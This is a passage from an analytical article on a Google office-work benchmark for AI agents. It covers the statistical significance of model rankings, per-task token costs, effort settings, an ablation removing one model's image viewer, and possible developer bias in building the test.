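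Pairing the scores by task matters because some tasks are hard for every model. If Fable scored 90%, 60% and 30% on three tasks and Carbon scored 88%, 58% and 28%, each model's average would depend heavily on which tasks Google chose, but Fable would lead by two points on any mix of those tasks.

Real scores are less tidy, but the same principle applies. Miller gives the formula for the standard error of a difference, which is the typical distance between the measured gap and the true one:

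SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × r × SE(A) × SE(B))

Here r is the correlation between the two models' scores across tasks. If r were zero, the interval for Fable's lead would run from about −2.6 to +7.1. The published interval is a third narrower, which implies that r is about 0.57. Without pairing the two models' scores by task, Google would have needed around 460 tasks to measure the lead as precisely.

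Singh and colleagues were also right to redraw whole tasks instead of single criteria. Treating the 7,888 climb criteria as independent evidence would give a standard error of about 0.8 points, which would make Fable's lead look highly significant. But criteria from one task tend to pass or fail together. An agent that misreads a floor plan, for example, may fail ten of them as a result. Miller found that ignoring such groups in a reading test made the standard error a third of the correct size. On MKA, it would be about half the correct size.

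### How strong is the evidence for a lead?

We can use the published interval to calculate several useful figures that Singh and colleagues don't give. This requires assuming that the averages from repeated samples would follow a bell curve, which is reasonable for 200 tasks.

- The standard error of the gap is the width of the interval divided by 3.92, or about 1.64 points.
- The gap is 2.22 ÷ 1.64 = 1.35 standard errors from zero.
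- The p-value is about 0.18. If the two models were equally good at this kind of work, a gap at least this large in one direction or the other would appear about 18% of the time. Researchers usually require less than 5%.

Multiplying the standard error by the square root of 200 gives a standard deviation of 23 points for the difference between the models on individual tasks, so gaps of 20 points or more in either direction must be common. If the differences followed a bell curve, Fable would do better than Carbon on only about 54% of tasks.

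These figures are for Climb-WSR. Rijo wrote that Google's report treats the gap between the overall scores, 73.3% and 71.9%, as noise, but the report has no paired interval for that gap. If the correlation between the models were again 0.57, the interval for the 1.37-point gap would run from about −0.8 to +3.5. The gap would be significant only if the correlation exceeded 0.83. Rijo's description is therefore probably fair, though Google didn't publish the test that would confirm it.

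Fable's lead may be real even though it isn't statistically significant. The interval for Climb-WSR includes zero, but it also includes a Fable lead of five points, and a two-point lead fits the data better than a tie does. Leaving aside any bias in the marking, a reader who began with no view about the two models could reasonably put the odds at about ten to one that Fable is better at this kind of work. Someone who expected leading models to be nearly equal would put the odds closer to even.

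The test was also too small to settle the matter. If Fable's true lead were exactly 2.22 points, a benchmark of 200 tasks would find a significant difference only about 27% of the time. Miller's formula gives the number of tasks needed for an 80% chance, using the standard deviation of 23.2 points:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 23.2² ÷ 2.22² ≈ 856

Google would need roughly 850 tasks, more than four times the 200 it has. At three to eight hours each, the extra 650 would take experts about 2,000 to 5,200 hours. With 200 tasks, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 4.6 points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

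That is respectable for a benchmark of this size. In one of Miller's worked examples, a test with 198 questions marked right or wrong could reliably detect only gaps of 13 points or more. MKA can detect smaller gaps mainly because its tasks give partial credit, which makes scores vary less. Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions, but an MKA task takes much more work to write than a question that a model can answer in a sentence.

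Singh and colleagues conclude that Carbon matches the best quality. To show this, they would need to choose a difference too small to matter and show that the true gap is smaller. The usual method, which uses a 90% interval, rules out a Fable lead of more than about 4.9 points. A customer who considers five points unimportant can therefore treat the models as equal, but a three-point lead is still possible and might matter to others.

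### Are the top three models indistinguishable?

Singh and colleagues support their claim about the top three with Climb-WSR intervals for Fable against Carbon and for Carbon against Opus 5.5. They give no interval for Fable against Opus, which has the largest gap of the three pairs at 3.55 points. Two small gaps can add up to a detectable one, so Fable against Opus needs its own test.

The three paired intervals in the report each extend 3.1 or 3.2 points either side of the gap. For the missing intervals, the table below uses an assumed 3.2 points on each side. All the p-values are calculated from the intervals.

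| Comparison on Climb-WSR | Gap in points | 95% interval | p-value | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable over Carbon | 2.22 | −0.94 to 5.49 | 0.18 | Published |
| Carbon over Opus 5.5 | 1.33 | −1.70 to 4.41 | 0.39 | Published |
| Carbon over Astra | 4.10 | 1.00 to 7.11 | 0.009 | Published |
| Fable over Opus 5.5 | 3.55 | 0.3 to 6.8 | 0.03 | Estimated |
| Opus 5.5 over Astra | 2.77 | −0.4 to 6.0 | 0.09 | Estimated |
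| Fable over Astra | 6.32 | 3.1 to 9.5 | 0.0001 | Estimated |

On this estimate, Fable's lead over Opus is significant. The result doesn't depend much on the assumed width of the interval. The interval excludes zero if Fable's and Opus's scores have a correlation of at least 0.51, and the published intervals imply correlations between 0.56 and 0.60 for the other pairs. The correlation might well be higher for Fable and Opus because they come from the same company.

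However, four models make six pairs, and the more pairs researchers test, the more likely they are to find a "significant" difference by luck. This is a common problem with rankings. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing test results, re-analysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

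Holm's method, a standard correction for multiple comparisons, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 6, the next with 0.05 ÷ 5, and so on until one fails. Fable's lead over Astra passes easily. Carbon's lead over Astra passes narrowly, with a p-value of 0.009 against a limit of 0.01. Fable's lead over Opus fails, with a p-value of 0.03 against a limit of 0.0125.

Google's claim about the top three is therefore defensible for someone comparing all four models. But a customer choosing only between Anthropic's two models is making only one comparison, which doesn't need the correction, so the test gives that customer moderate evidence that Fable is better.

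The four models are also difficult to divide into a leading group and a laggard, because Opus is hard to distinguish from both Carbon above it and Astra below it. Singh and colleagues say that Fable and Carbon significantly outperform Astra, but they don't say this of Opus, and the estimated interval suggests that Opus's lead over Astra isn't significant.

### What a single run leaves out

Each model attempted each task once, and the autorater marked each attempt once. An agent given the same task twice may open different files or make different mistakes, so its score can change. Singh and colleagues list as a limitation that their intervals "capture task sampling but not run-to-run agent or grader variance".

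This makes the intervals sound worse than they are. Miller divides a model's score on a task into the average it would get over many attempts and the luck of one attempt. Both parts contribute to the uncertainty in the model's overall average:

variance of the average = (variance between tasks + average variance between attempts) ÷ number of tasks

Google's intervals already include run-to-run variation, as long as it is independent from one task to the next, because the score from a single attempt reflects the luck of that attempt. If Fable and Carbon were equally good at every task and differed only by luck, Fable might finish 15 points ahead on one task and 20 behind on the next. The bootstrap would use those differences and produce a wide interval around zero. Random marking errors would widen the interval in the same way.

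They leave out anything that shifts all of a model's scores together. If a company's servers had a fault while Google was testing that company's model, all 200 scores might be lower than usual. An autorater that was consistently lenient towards one model would raise all of that model's scores. Redrawing the tasks can't reveal either problem, because the shift would be present in every draw.

The report contains a little evidence of how much scores vary by chance. In a test without the image viewer, Carbon attempted the same engineering task twice and scored 86.2% and 78.7% overall. The second attempt missed places where holes were too close to a wall or to each other. Chance alone produced this 7.5-point difference, but on only one task and with a restricted agent.

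The full experiment on the image viewer gives a rough upper limit on the effect of luck. Removing the viewer lowered Carbon's Climb-WSR by 5.94 points, with an interval from 4.49 to 7.39, which implies a standard error of 0.74 points. Part of that uncertainty comes from luck and part from some tasks depending on sight more than others, so luck should account for less than 0.74 points. The limit may be higher for single runs, because Google averaged two or three attempts in the examples it describes. If it averaged three throughout, the limit for a single run would be about 1.3 points. Two complete runs of Carbon would then typically differ by a point or so at most, which is still large compared with a lead of 2.22 points.

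### Did Artificial Analysis repeat the test?

Artificial Analysis published Climb-WSR scores of 57%, 54% and 53% for Fable, Carbon and Opus 5.5, and Google's scores round to the same figures. Its results are a useful check on Google's only if Artificial Analysis ran the models again rather than republishing Google's results.

Most of the evidence suggests that Artificial Analysis ran the test separately from Google. Artificial Analysis writes "We run every task in Stirrup" and lists the web-fetch tool missing from Google's description. Its leaderboard includes many models that aren't in Google's report. The company's page about another test, *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, also lists its other benchmarks and calls MKA the company's own "implementation" of Google's benchmark.

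The different costs are weaker evidence of separate runs than they seem. Artificial Analysis reported a cost 9% lower than Google's for Fable and 12% higher for Carbon. For the tests in its main index, Artificial Analysis calculates costs from typical rates of caching (a discount for input that a model has read before) instead of the rates during the test. If it did the same for MKA, the same runs could have produced different costs.

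The matching scores are some evidence against a separate run. If two runs of the same model typically differed by one point, all three scores would round to Google's numbers about one time in 20; if they typically differed by half a point, about one time in five. Neither chance is low enough to outweigh the company's statement that it runs the tasks itself, so a separate run is the more probable explanation. However, neither partner says outright that the published scores for these models come from a separate run.

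Artificial Analysis describes Fable's advantage over Carbon as about two points, close to Google's 2.22. If that figure came from a separate run, it supports Google's measurement and makes it less likely that a temporary fault or an unusually lucky run produced the lead. It wouldn't rule out a bias in the marking, because Artificial Analysis also uses GPT-6 Luna as the judge.

Repeating the test on the same tasks can't show how the models would do on different ones. If Google's 200 tasks happen to suit Fable, they will suit it again. If run-to-run luck accounts for half the variance in the differences between Fable and Carbon, running both models five times would narrow the interval from about 3.2 points on each side to 2.5. No number of repeats would bring it below 2.3, so a lead of 2.22 points would still not be significant.

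Repeat runs are much better at showing which model does best on these particular tasks. Under the same assumption, five runs of each model would measure that gap to within about one point and would cost roughly $41,000 in total at Google's average prices. Google would need to write more tasks to learn more about visual office work in general.

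## Why did Claude Fable 5.2 cost six times as much?

Fable cost more mainly because it did more work on each task, and partly because Anthropic charges more for its tokens. Singh and colleagues report these averages per task:

| Model | Turns | Input tokens | Output tokens | Total tokens | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 128.8 | 40.10M | 378,900 | 40.48M | 83.2 | $35.28 |
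| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.4 | 19.75M | 208,800 | 19.96M | 33.8 | $10.29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.0 | 2.39M | 42,000 | 2.43M | 18.5 | $6.03 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 46.6 | 6.92M | 129,500 | 7.05M | 29.2 | $5.63 |

Fable's turns, output tokens and running time were each nearly three times Carbon's. But its total token count was 5.7 times as high, because an agent's input grows faster than the number of turns.

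### Why agents use so much input

Input makes up at least 98% of the tokens for all four models, because the harness resends the job's growing history at every turn. Suppose each turn adds 5,000 tokens. The model reads 5,000 tokens on the first turn, 10,000 on the second and 15,000 on the third. Over 10 turns it reads 275,000 tokens in total, and doubling the number of turns to 20 nearly quadruples that to 1,050,000.

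Fable's runs show the same effect. Fable took 2.8 times as many turns as Carbon and read about 311,000 tokens per turn on average, compared with Carbon's 148,000, so it read 5.8 times as much input in total.

At full price, this rereading would be very expensive, so AI companies reduce the cost with prompt caching. A model has to process all of its input before it can reply. With caching, the company stores the results of that processing for a short time, so the model only has to process the new input at the next turn. The company charges a much lower rate for the rest. According to Singh and colleagues, between 93.7% and 97.7% of the input in their test came from a cache.

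Anthropic's *Pricing* lists cached input at 10% of the ordinary input price for most Claude models. Fable's cached input costs $0.20 per million tokens, which is 2.5% of its ordinary price of $8. At the usual 10% rate, an average MKA task would have cost about $59 with Fable. Without caching, it would have cost about $336 with Fable and $30 with Carbon.

### Rebuilding the bills

The published token counts and list prices are enough to check Google's cost figures. The prices below are in dollars per million tokens. The Fable prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the others come from Google Cloud, OpenAI and Anthropic price lists.

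| Model | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $10.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $12.50 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, to 30 November | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, from 1 December | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |

Anthropic and OpenAI charge 25% more than their ordinary input price for text they store in the cache, so new input costs $10 with Fable instead of $8. Google has no such charge for Carbon.

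Fable's output cost 0.3789 million × $40, or $15.16 per task. That leaves $20.12 for the 40.10 million input tokens. If c is the share of input that came from the cache, then:

40.10 × (0.20 × c + 10 × (1 − c)) = 20.12

This gives c = 0.969. A cached share of 96.9% is within the range that Singh and colleagues report, so their figure of $35.28 is consistent with Anthropic's list prices. The same calculation for the other models gives the following bills, with Carbon at its standard price:

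| Model | Cached share | New input | Cached input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 96.9% | $12.35 | $7.77 | $15.16 | $35.28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.7% | $2.25 | $3.86 | $4.18 | $10.29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.4% | $1.67 | $2.26 | $2.10 | $6.03 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 93.7% | $1.74 | $1.30 | $2.59 | $5.63 |

The calculation assumes Google's totals, so it has to be checked against the cached shares instead. These come out at 93.7% for Carbon and 97.7% for Opus, exactly the two ends of the published range. At Carbon's introductory price, a bill of $5.63 would require a cached share of 72%, far below the range. Google therefore almost certainly used the standard price, even though customers could get the model for half as much when the report came out.

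At the introductory price, an average task would have cost about $2.82 with Carbon, and Fable would have been 12.5 times as expensive. Google did not use that price, so its comparison favoured Carbon less than it could have. This also makes the comparison more useful to anyone choosing a model now, because the introductory offer ended on 30 November.

Total tokens are also a poor guide to cost. Output made up less than 1% of Fable's tokens but 43% of its bill. About three quarters of that output was reasoning, which cost $11.47 per task, or twice Carbon's entire bill. Fable also read 32 million more cached tokens than Carbon did, but these account for only about $6.50 of the $30 difference.

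### More tokens or higher prices?

Fable's heavier use of tokens raised its cost more than its higher prices did. At Carbon's standard rates, Fable's tokens would cost $20.29 for an average task, which is 3.6 times Carbon's actual cost. Fable's higher prices multiply that by 1.7, to $35.28. If we instead price Carbon's tokens at Fable's rates, an average task would cost $10.83, so prices account for a factor of 1.9 and token use for a factor of 3.3.

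Opus 5.5's prices match Carbon's standard prices, except for the charge for storing new input. Opus still cost 1.8 times as much as Carbon, and nearly all of the difference came from its longer runs.

GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, used about a third as many tokens as Carbon, and at Carbon's rates its work would have cost only $1.83 per task. But OpenAI's rates are much higher, especially for cached input, which costs five times as much as Carbon's, so Astra was slightly more expensive overall. OpenAI also doubles its input rates for prompts of more than 272,000 tokens, but this probably had little effect because Astra's prompts averaged about 82,000.

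### How much depends on the effort setting?

In Artificial Analysis' results, Fable cost only about five times as much as Carbon ($31.97 against $6.29). Carbon's launch discount isn't the reason, because Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) says its figures use the standard price.

Artificial Analysis ran Fable at "max" effort and Carbon at "high". Google probably used the same settings, since its scores and costs are so similar to Artificial Analysis's. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons and how long it works before stopping. Fable's predecessor, Fable 5.1, had five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Each company defines its own levels, so Carbon's "high" isn't necessarily equivalent to Fable's. But max is Fable's most expensive setting, and customers can choose a lower one.

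Artificial Analysis' announcement gives no MKA result for Fable at a lower setting. Results from other tests suggest that the saving could be large:

- On FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 cost $44.70 per task at max and $6.72 at high. Its score at max was lower than at xhigh. At high, it scored about the same as Opus 5.5 at max, which cost $12.82 despite having half Fable's token prices.
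- On Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a combination of several tests, Fable 5.1 scored 66 at max for $3.76 per task and 65 at xhigh for $2.72, as Artificial Analysis (2026) found.
- On AA-Briefcase, the office-work test, the older Claude Opus 5 cost $17.79 per task at max and $10.41 at high, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that its average number of turns fell from 103 to 76. Even at high, it ranked above every other company's model at the time.

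AA-Briefcase is the most similar of these to MKA, but its result is for a different model. If Fable saved the same proportion on MKA, it would cost about $21 per task at high effort, or 3.7 times as much as Carbon. If it saved as much as it did on FrontierCode, it would cost about $5, slightly less than Carbon. That range is too wide to be much use for planning, but it shows that the sixfold difference may not hold at other settings.

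The scores would probably change too. Fable leads Carbon by only 1.37 points overall, so a small loss of quality could remove its lead. LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026), an article in the French trade press, found Fable less effective at medium and low effort. A customer could also run Carbon at a lower setting, so a fair comparison would test both models at several settings and plot their scores against their costs.

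Fable at max is also expensive on other work. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports an average cost of $26.54 per task on the Intelligence Index, the highest of the 73 models compared and 3.4 times Carbon's $7.76. The difference on MKA is larger, perhaps because long jobs with many files let Fable keep working for longer.

### Cheaper models and the Pareto frontier

A model is on the Pareto frontier if no other model both scores higher and costs less. A customer who cares only about score and cost can ignore any model off the frontier. Opus 5.5, for example, is off it because Carbon scored higher and cost less.

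Singh and colleagues draw their frontier using tokens instead of dollars, and they place Astra, Carbon and Fable on it. Astra qualifies because it used the fewest tokens. But customers pay in dollars, and by Google's figures Carbon cost less than Astra and performed better, so a frontier drawn in dollars would include only Carbon and Fable. Artificial Analysis uses dollars and also places Astra on the frontier, so Astra must have cost less than Carbon in its figures. The two models' costs are so close that a small difference in measurement is enough to reverse their order.

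Artificial Analysis' frontier also includes much cheaper models. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost $1.11 per task, about 1/29 of Fable's cost, and scored within 10 points of Fable on the harder checks. Fable scored 57% on those, so Sol must have scored at least about 47%.

Google's method of choosing the harder checks may make Sol look worse than it is. Sol was one of the four earlier models on the panel, so every check it couldn't pass reliably went into the harder set. Fable and Carbon weren't on the panel, so their results didn't affect which checks Google chose.

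Each further improvement costs more than the last. By Artificial Analysis' figures, moving from Sol to Carbon costs an extra $5.18 per task and gains up to seven points on the harder checks. Moving from Carbon to Fable costs another $25.68 per task and gains about two points.

### What does the extra $30 buy?

By Google's figures, Fable costs $29.65 more per task than Carbon and scores 1.37 points higher overall, if the lead is real. The average rubric has 71 checks, so that lead amounts to about one more check passed per task. Carbon's work fails about 20 of the 71 checks, and Fable's fails about 19.

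An expert would need to correct either version, so the cost of the expert's time matters more than the cost of the tokens. If the expert costs $60 an hour, a firm could use Carbon and pay for an extra half hour of review for the same money as Fable. Carbon with the extra review gives a better result if the expert can find and fix more than one mistake in that time. Fable is the better choice if one more mistake would take longer than half an hour to fix, or if nobody available could recognise it. This could easily be true of a mistake in a structural calculation, but is unlikely for a missing chart label.

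At 1,000 reports a month, the cost difference comes to nearly $30,000, so Carbon or even Sol is a more sensible place to start.

Fable also takes longer, averaging 83 minutes per task compared with Carbon's 29. It probably spends most of that time writing, since it would need about an hour to produce its 378,900 output tokens at the 103 tokens per second that Artificial Analysis measured. The extra time hardly matters for an overnight job, but it does if someone is waiting to make corrections. Anthropic sells a fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly for double the price, which would raise the cost of an average task to about $70.

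Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday knowledge work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, similarly advises reserving Fable for unusually difficult, complex or long tasks. On MKA, Opus cost $25 less than Fable and scored 2.3 points lower overall, so it is a reasonable choice for a firm that already uses Anthropic's models. Other firms would do better with Carbon, which scored higher than Opus and cost less.

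The averages may not apply to a particular firm's work, because the two models' scores often differ by 20 points or more on a single task. Artificial Analysis found that Fable led in four of the ten sectors and tied for the lead in a fifth, while Carbon led in healthcare. These results are weak evidence for choosing a model by industry, because each sector has 20 tasks and the typical error in the difference between two models is about five points. A firm that often does the same type of job could learn more by trying both models on its own files. Running 20 tasks would cost about $700 with Fable and $110 with Carbon, and would be enough to show a large difference but not one of a point or two.

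## How much of the score depends on looking at images?

When Google removed Gemini 4 Carbon's image viewer, Carbon's overall score on MKA fell by 4.6 points, to about 67%. That drop is larger than the gap between the first and last of the four models, but Carbon still earned most of its marks without viewing any images. Its score fell much more on photographs and medical scans than on technical drawings.

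### Google's claim about earlier tests

In the blog post that Rijo quotes, Doshi and Caine wrote, "Most knowledge work benchmarks can be solved with text alone." The main evidence for this comes from GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025. In GDPval, as in MKA, an agent receives a set of working files and has to produce a finished piece of professional work. The tasks cover 44 occupations, and graders mostly choose the better of two pieces of work without knowing who made them. The files include PDFs and slide decks, but Singh and colleagues argue that a program can extract nearly everything important from them.

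The evidence doesn't support the word "most". Singh and colleagues list ten other benchmarks and rate four as requiring vision, three as partly requiring it, and three (GDPval and two spreadsheet tests) as not requiring it. One of the four, Surge AI's *GDP.pdf* (2026), has 100 questions about professional documents, with tasks such as counting the fixtures on a floor plan. It supplies the documents with the question and requires a written answer, so it doesn't test whether an agent would choose to look at them. Google's claim is more convincing for tests where agents produce files, though GDPval is the only such test on which Google tried removing the viewer.

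### Removing the image viewer

Singh and colleagues ran Carbon on MKA and GDPval with and without the viewer. Either way, Carbon could run code, search the web and use programs that extract text from pictures or analyse their pixels. The same autorater marked both benchmarks, and for GDPval it used the expert-written rubrics that came with the public tasks.

| Effect of removing the viewer | MKA | GDPval |
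|---|---|---|
| Overall score, in points | −4.58 (−5.51 to −3.65) | +0.08 (−0.62 to +0.78) |
| Harder (climb) checks, in points | −5.94 (−7.39 to −4.49) | No such split |
| Easier (regression) checks, in points | −1.96 | No such split |
| Input tokens | 1.85 times as many | 0.89 times as many |
| Output tokens | 1.40 times as many | 1.05 times as many |
| Turns | 1.28 times as many | 0.95 times as many |

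The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. On GDPval, Carbon scored 88.1% with the viewer and 88.2% without it, and the interval rules out a loss of more than about 0.6 points from removing it. This is good evidence that Carbon could meet GDPval's written requirements without looking at images. It is weaker evidence about how Carbon would do under GDPval's usual marking method, in which a person compares two reports, because a badly placed chart might put that person off without failing any check in a rubric.

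Carbon did worse on MKA and used more tokens. At its standard prices and with the same share of cached input, the extra tokens would raise the cost of an average task from $5.63 to about $9.25.

Carbon used many of those tokens to examine images without viewing them directly. It wrote programs that redrew parts of an image as text characters, with denser symbols for darker areas, and then read the result. Sometimes it used Braille characters, whose small dots can show finer detail than letters. It also used OpenCV, a free library of image-analysis tools, to find edges and measure the distances between them.

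### Where code worked and where it failed

Singh and colleagues describe two tasks in detail. The figures are averages over a few runs of each.

| Task | Image viewer | Harder checks | Overall | Input tokens | Output tokens | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine part | Yes | 76.3% | 88.7% | 1.36M | 64,100 | 21.7 |
| Machine part | No | 63.3% | 82.4% | 6.21M | 113,900 | 51.0 |
| Road inspection | Yes | 86.7% | 96.0% | 4.87M | 94,000 | 43.0 |
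| Road inspection | No | 14.3% | 64.7% | 18.06M | 207,500 | 76.5 |

In the machine-part task, the agent had to judge from a drawing stored as an image whether a workshop could make the part. With the viewer, Carbon read the dimensions directly, and in all three runs it found the two features that mattered most to that judgment.

Without the viewer, Carbon ran code 49 times, including 30 attempts to scan or redraw the drawing. It measured the distance between two edges in pixels, extracted the printed dimension beside them, and calculated the number of pixels per inch, which let it measure other parts of the drawing. One of its two runs caught both features and came close to the average overall score with the viewer. The other missed badly spaced holes and scored 7.5 points lower. Carbon had recovered most of the marks, but an engineer relying on the weaker report could have sent a faulty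 design to the workshop.

In the road task, the agent had to match the damage in the photographs to categories in a manual and estimate the cost of repairing it, including any defects missing from the written log. With the viewer, Carbon found the unlisted potholes in every run and matched them to the right category.

Without it, Carbon used 67 of its 84 tool calls for image processing. It extracted the photographs, mapped cracks, printed the pictures as text characters and searched for matching points in the manual's illustrations. In one text picture, the pothole appears as a dark cluster of characters, but Carbon didn't recognise it. In every run it concluded that the photographs contained no unlisted damage, and it failed every check that depended on finding some.

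The difference between the tasks makes sense because a program can locate the sharp lines and printed measurements in a drawing, while a pothole in a photograph may be only a slightly darker area of a rough surface. Recognising the pothole depends on seeing the shading as a hollow.

The road estimate missed the damage it was supposed to find but still scored 64.7% overall, because the rubric also covered work that didn't depend on the photographs. A client might not notice the problem. *GDP.pdf* warns of similar failures with documents, where a model cites a real clause that doesn't govern the question. In both cases, someone has to check the source to find the error.

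### Is a loss of five points large?

Most of the marks don't require the viewer. Without it, Carbon kept about 94% of its overall score and 89% of its score on the harder checks. On an average task, it failed the equivalent of about three more of the 71 checks.

The loss is large compared with the differences between models. It is 3.3 times Fable's overall lead over Carbon and 2.7 times Fable's lead on the harder checks. Without the viewer, Carbon would have finished behind GPT-6 Astra on both measures.

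The experiment also understates how much the tasks depend on visual information, because Carbon still had the pictures after the viewer was removed, and its code recovered some of what was in them. Artificial Analysis calls the visual files "genuinely required" for the tasks, which can be true even if an agent sometimes manages without the viewer. Google would have to run the tasks with the pictures deleted to find out how much of the score depends on the information in them.

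However, agents use the viewer to check their own work as well as to read the input files, so some of the loss may come from layout mistakes that Carbon couldn't check for, such as overlapping text on slides. Google could separate the two effects by letting an agent view only the input files in one test and only its own output in another. Layout is still unlikely to be the main difficulty in MKA. Artificial Analysis found that tasks requiring a plain text file, which has almost no layout to get wrong, were among the hardest, and no model scored above 52% on the harder checks for those tasks.

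Some tasks lost far more than the average of 5.94 points. On photographs and medical images, including ultrasound scans, X-rays and pictures of circuit boards, Singh and colleagues report drops of 34 to 72 points on the harder checks. They don't say how many tasks were affected, but their confidence interval implies that the loss had a standard deviation of about 10.5 points across tasks. With that average and spread, Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in statistics, allows at most about 24 of the 200 tasks to have lost 34 points or more. The real number is probably lower, since the inequality assumes the most extreme distribution of losses possible.

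The five-point average is therefore a poor guide for a firm that works mainly with site photographs or scans, because an agent that can't see is close to useless for that work.

### Seeing badly

Removing the viewer shows how much Carbon's score depends on seeing images, but not how much Carbon loses by misreading them when it has the viewer. Even with the viewer, it fails about 28% of the checks by weight, and Google doesn't say how many of those failures are visual. Singh and colleagues note that models that view an image directly can still misjudge its geometry or report what would be expected instead of what the image shows.

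Scores on other tests vary. Carbon scores 89% on MMMU-Pro's single-turn questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark*. VIALS-AA, the test with scientific images, is harder. Artificial Analysis gave each model 161 questions three times, and no model answered more than 64% of them correctly on all three attempts.

Looking more often didn't reliably help on VIALS-AA. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used 3.6 times as many tool calls per question as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored 60% to Sol's 59%. In the protein question described earlier, Sonnet calculated a weight of about 48.7 kilodaltons from the faint spot and 53 from the printed label beside it. The correct range was 40 to 50, so a model that measured the label would be wrong however many times it measured. Grok 4.7's wrong answer of 50 to 70 is consistent with using the label.

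Some models also gave inconsistent answers when asked the same question again. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, each answered about three quarters of the questions correctly in at least one of three tries. Astra got 63% right all three times, but Kimi got only 45%. Google ran each agent on MKA only once, so its results don't show whether an agent that read a blueprint correctly would do so again.

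### Would other models lose as much as Carbon?

Google tested only Carbon without the viewer, and acknowledges that other models may depend on vision to different degrees. The number of turns a model takes is a poor guide to how much it depends on vision. Astra used the fewest turns on MKA, but it relied on sight alone for the protein question. A model that relies on sight might lose more without the viewer than one that measures everything with code.

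Astra may have another way to compensate. Eam and Skye (2026), in *What Did Astra See?*, converted a small picture of a playing card into a text file containing only the colour values of its pixels. They didn't tell Astra that the picture was a card or how wide it was, and they told it to use tools only to read the file. Astra worked out that the numbers were image data and correctly guessed that they showed the jack of spades. It did so again after they changed the picture's width.

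This suggests that Astra might still be able to get some information from images without the viewer, because it could print the pixel values with code and read them as text. But the test used a very familiar image of 100 by 150 pixels, which takes 45,000 numbers to describe. A blueprint of 3,000 by 2,000 pixels would take 18 million, far too many for a million-token context window. Astra would have to shrink the drawing or read it in small pieces, and could easily miss the detail it needed.

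Internet access makes the results harder to interpret for every model. Some of MKA's input files are public documents, such as American companies' annual filings, so an agent that couldn't read a chart in one might find the same figures in the text of the filing online. Carbon could search the web both with and without the viewer, so successful searches would make the viewer seem less important than it is.

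Google hasn't reported how often agents found answers this way. It could check their search records or rerun the test without internet access. The effect is probably smallest for private material, such as a patient's scan or a contractor's site photographs, because the answers are unlikely to be online.

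## Does it matter that Google built the test?

Google's researchers designed MKA, ran the comparison and published it on the day Gemini 4 Carbon went on general sale, so they had an interest in the result. Nothing suggests that they rigged it, and several features of the test make some kinds of favouritism difficult. But outsiders can't tell whether Carbon trained on the tasks or on similar ones. Such training would have helped Carbon, so this uncertainty casts more doubt on its near-tie with Claude Fable 5.2 than on Fable's first place.

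Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of AI, notes cases where models did worse in independent tests than their developers had reported.

### What Google chose to measure

A developer can favour its own model without cheating, by testing what the model does well. Google chose jobs that depend on images, which Carbon reads well, and emphasised cost, where Carbon had its largest advantage over Fable.

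The results by sector provide little evidence that the tasks suited Gemini models in particular. Artificial Analysis found that Anthropic's models lead in eight of the ten sectors on the public leaderboard, while Google's lead in the other two, science and healthcare. Carbon might still have finished lower on a different set of visual tasks.

Google's choice of models made more difference to the cost comparison. Its report compares Carbon with three models that all cost more. The leaderboard also includes models cheaper than Carbon, and its Pareto frontier has four models from OpenAI and one from Google. GPT-6.1 Sol cost about a sixth as much as Carbon, which itself cost roughly a sixth as much as Fable. Google had already run Sol three times on the tasks to help define the harder checks, so it could have reported Sol's cost and overall score. It had a reasonable excuse for leaving Sol out,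 since Sol is an older model, but a customer who read only Google's report wouldn't learn that such a cheap model came within 10 points of the top score.

A developer can also give its own model better instructions. In Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), a podcast interview with the testing company's founders, Micah Hill-Smith recalled that Google once used a special prompting method so that Gemini 1.0 Ultra would beat GPT-4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. On MKA, all four models had the same instructions, tools and limits, which rules out that advantage.

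Another method is to test many versions of a model and publish the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between their answers. A few companies could privately test several versions there and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

Picking the best of several runs can raise a model's score through luck alone. If chance typically moves a model's score on a full run of MKA by one point, the best of five runs will typically be about 1.2 points above the model's true average, and the best of 27 about two points above. Fable's lead on the harder checks is only 2.2 points. Singh and colleagues say they ran each model once per task for the comparison, but they don't say how often Google tested Carbon on MKA during development. Artificial Analysis' score of 54% for Carbon, which probably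 came from a separate run, makes it less likely that Google picked a lucky run.

### Did Carbon train on the tasks?

Private tasks help prevent contamination, which is when a model has trained on a test's questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) added more private tests to its Intelligence Index in September "to prevent gaming". By late October, 60% of the index relied on private questions or answers (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

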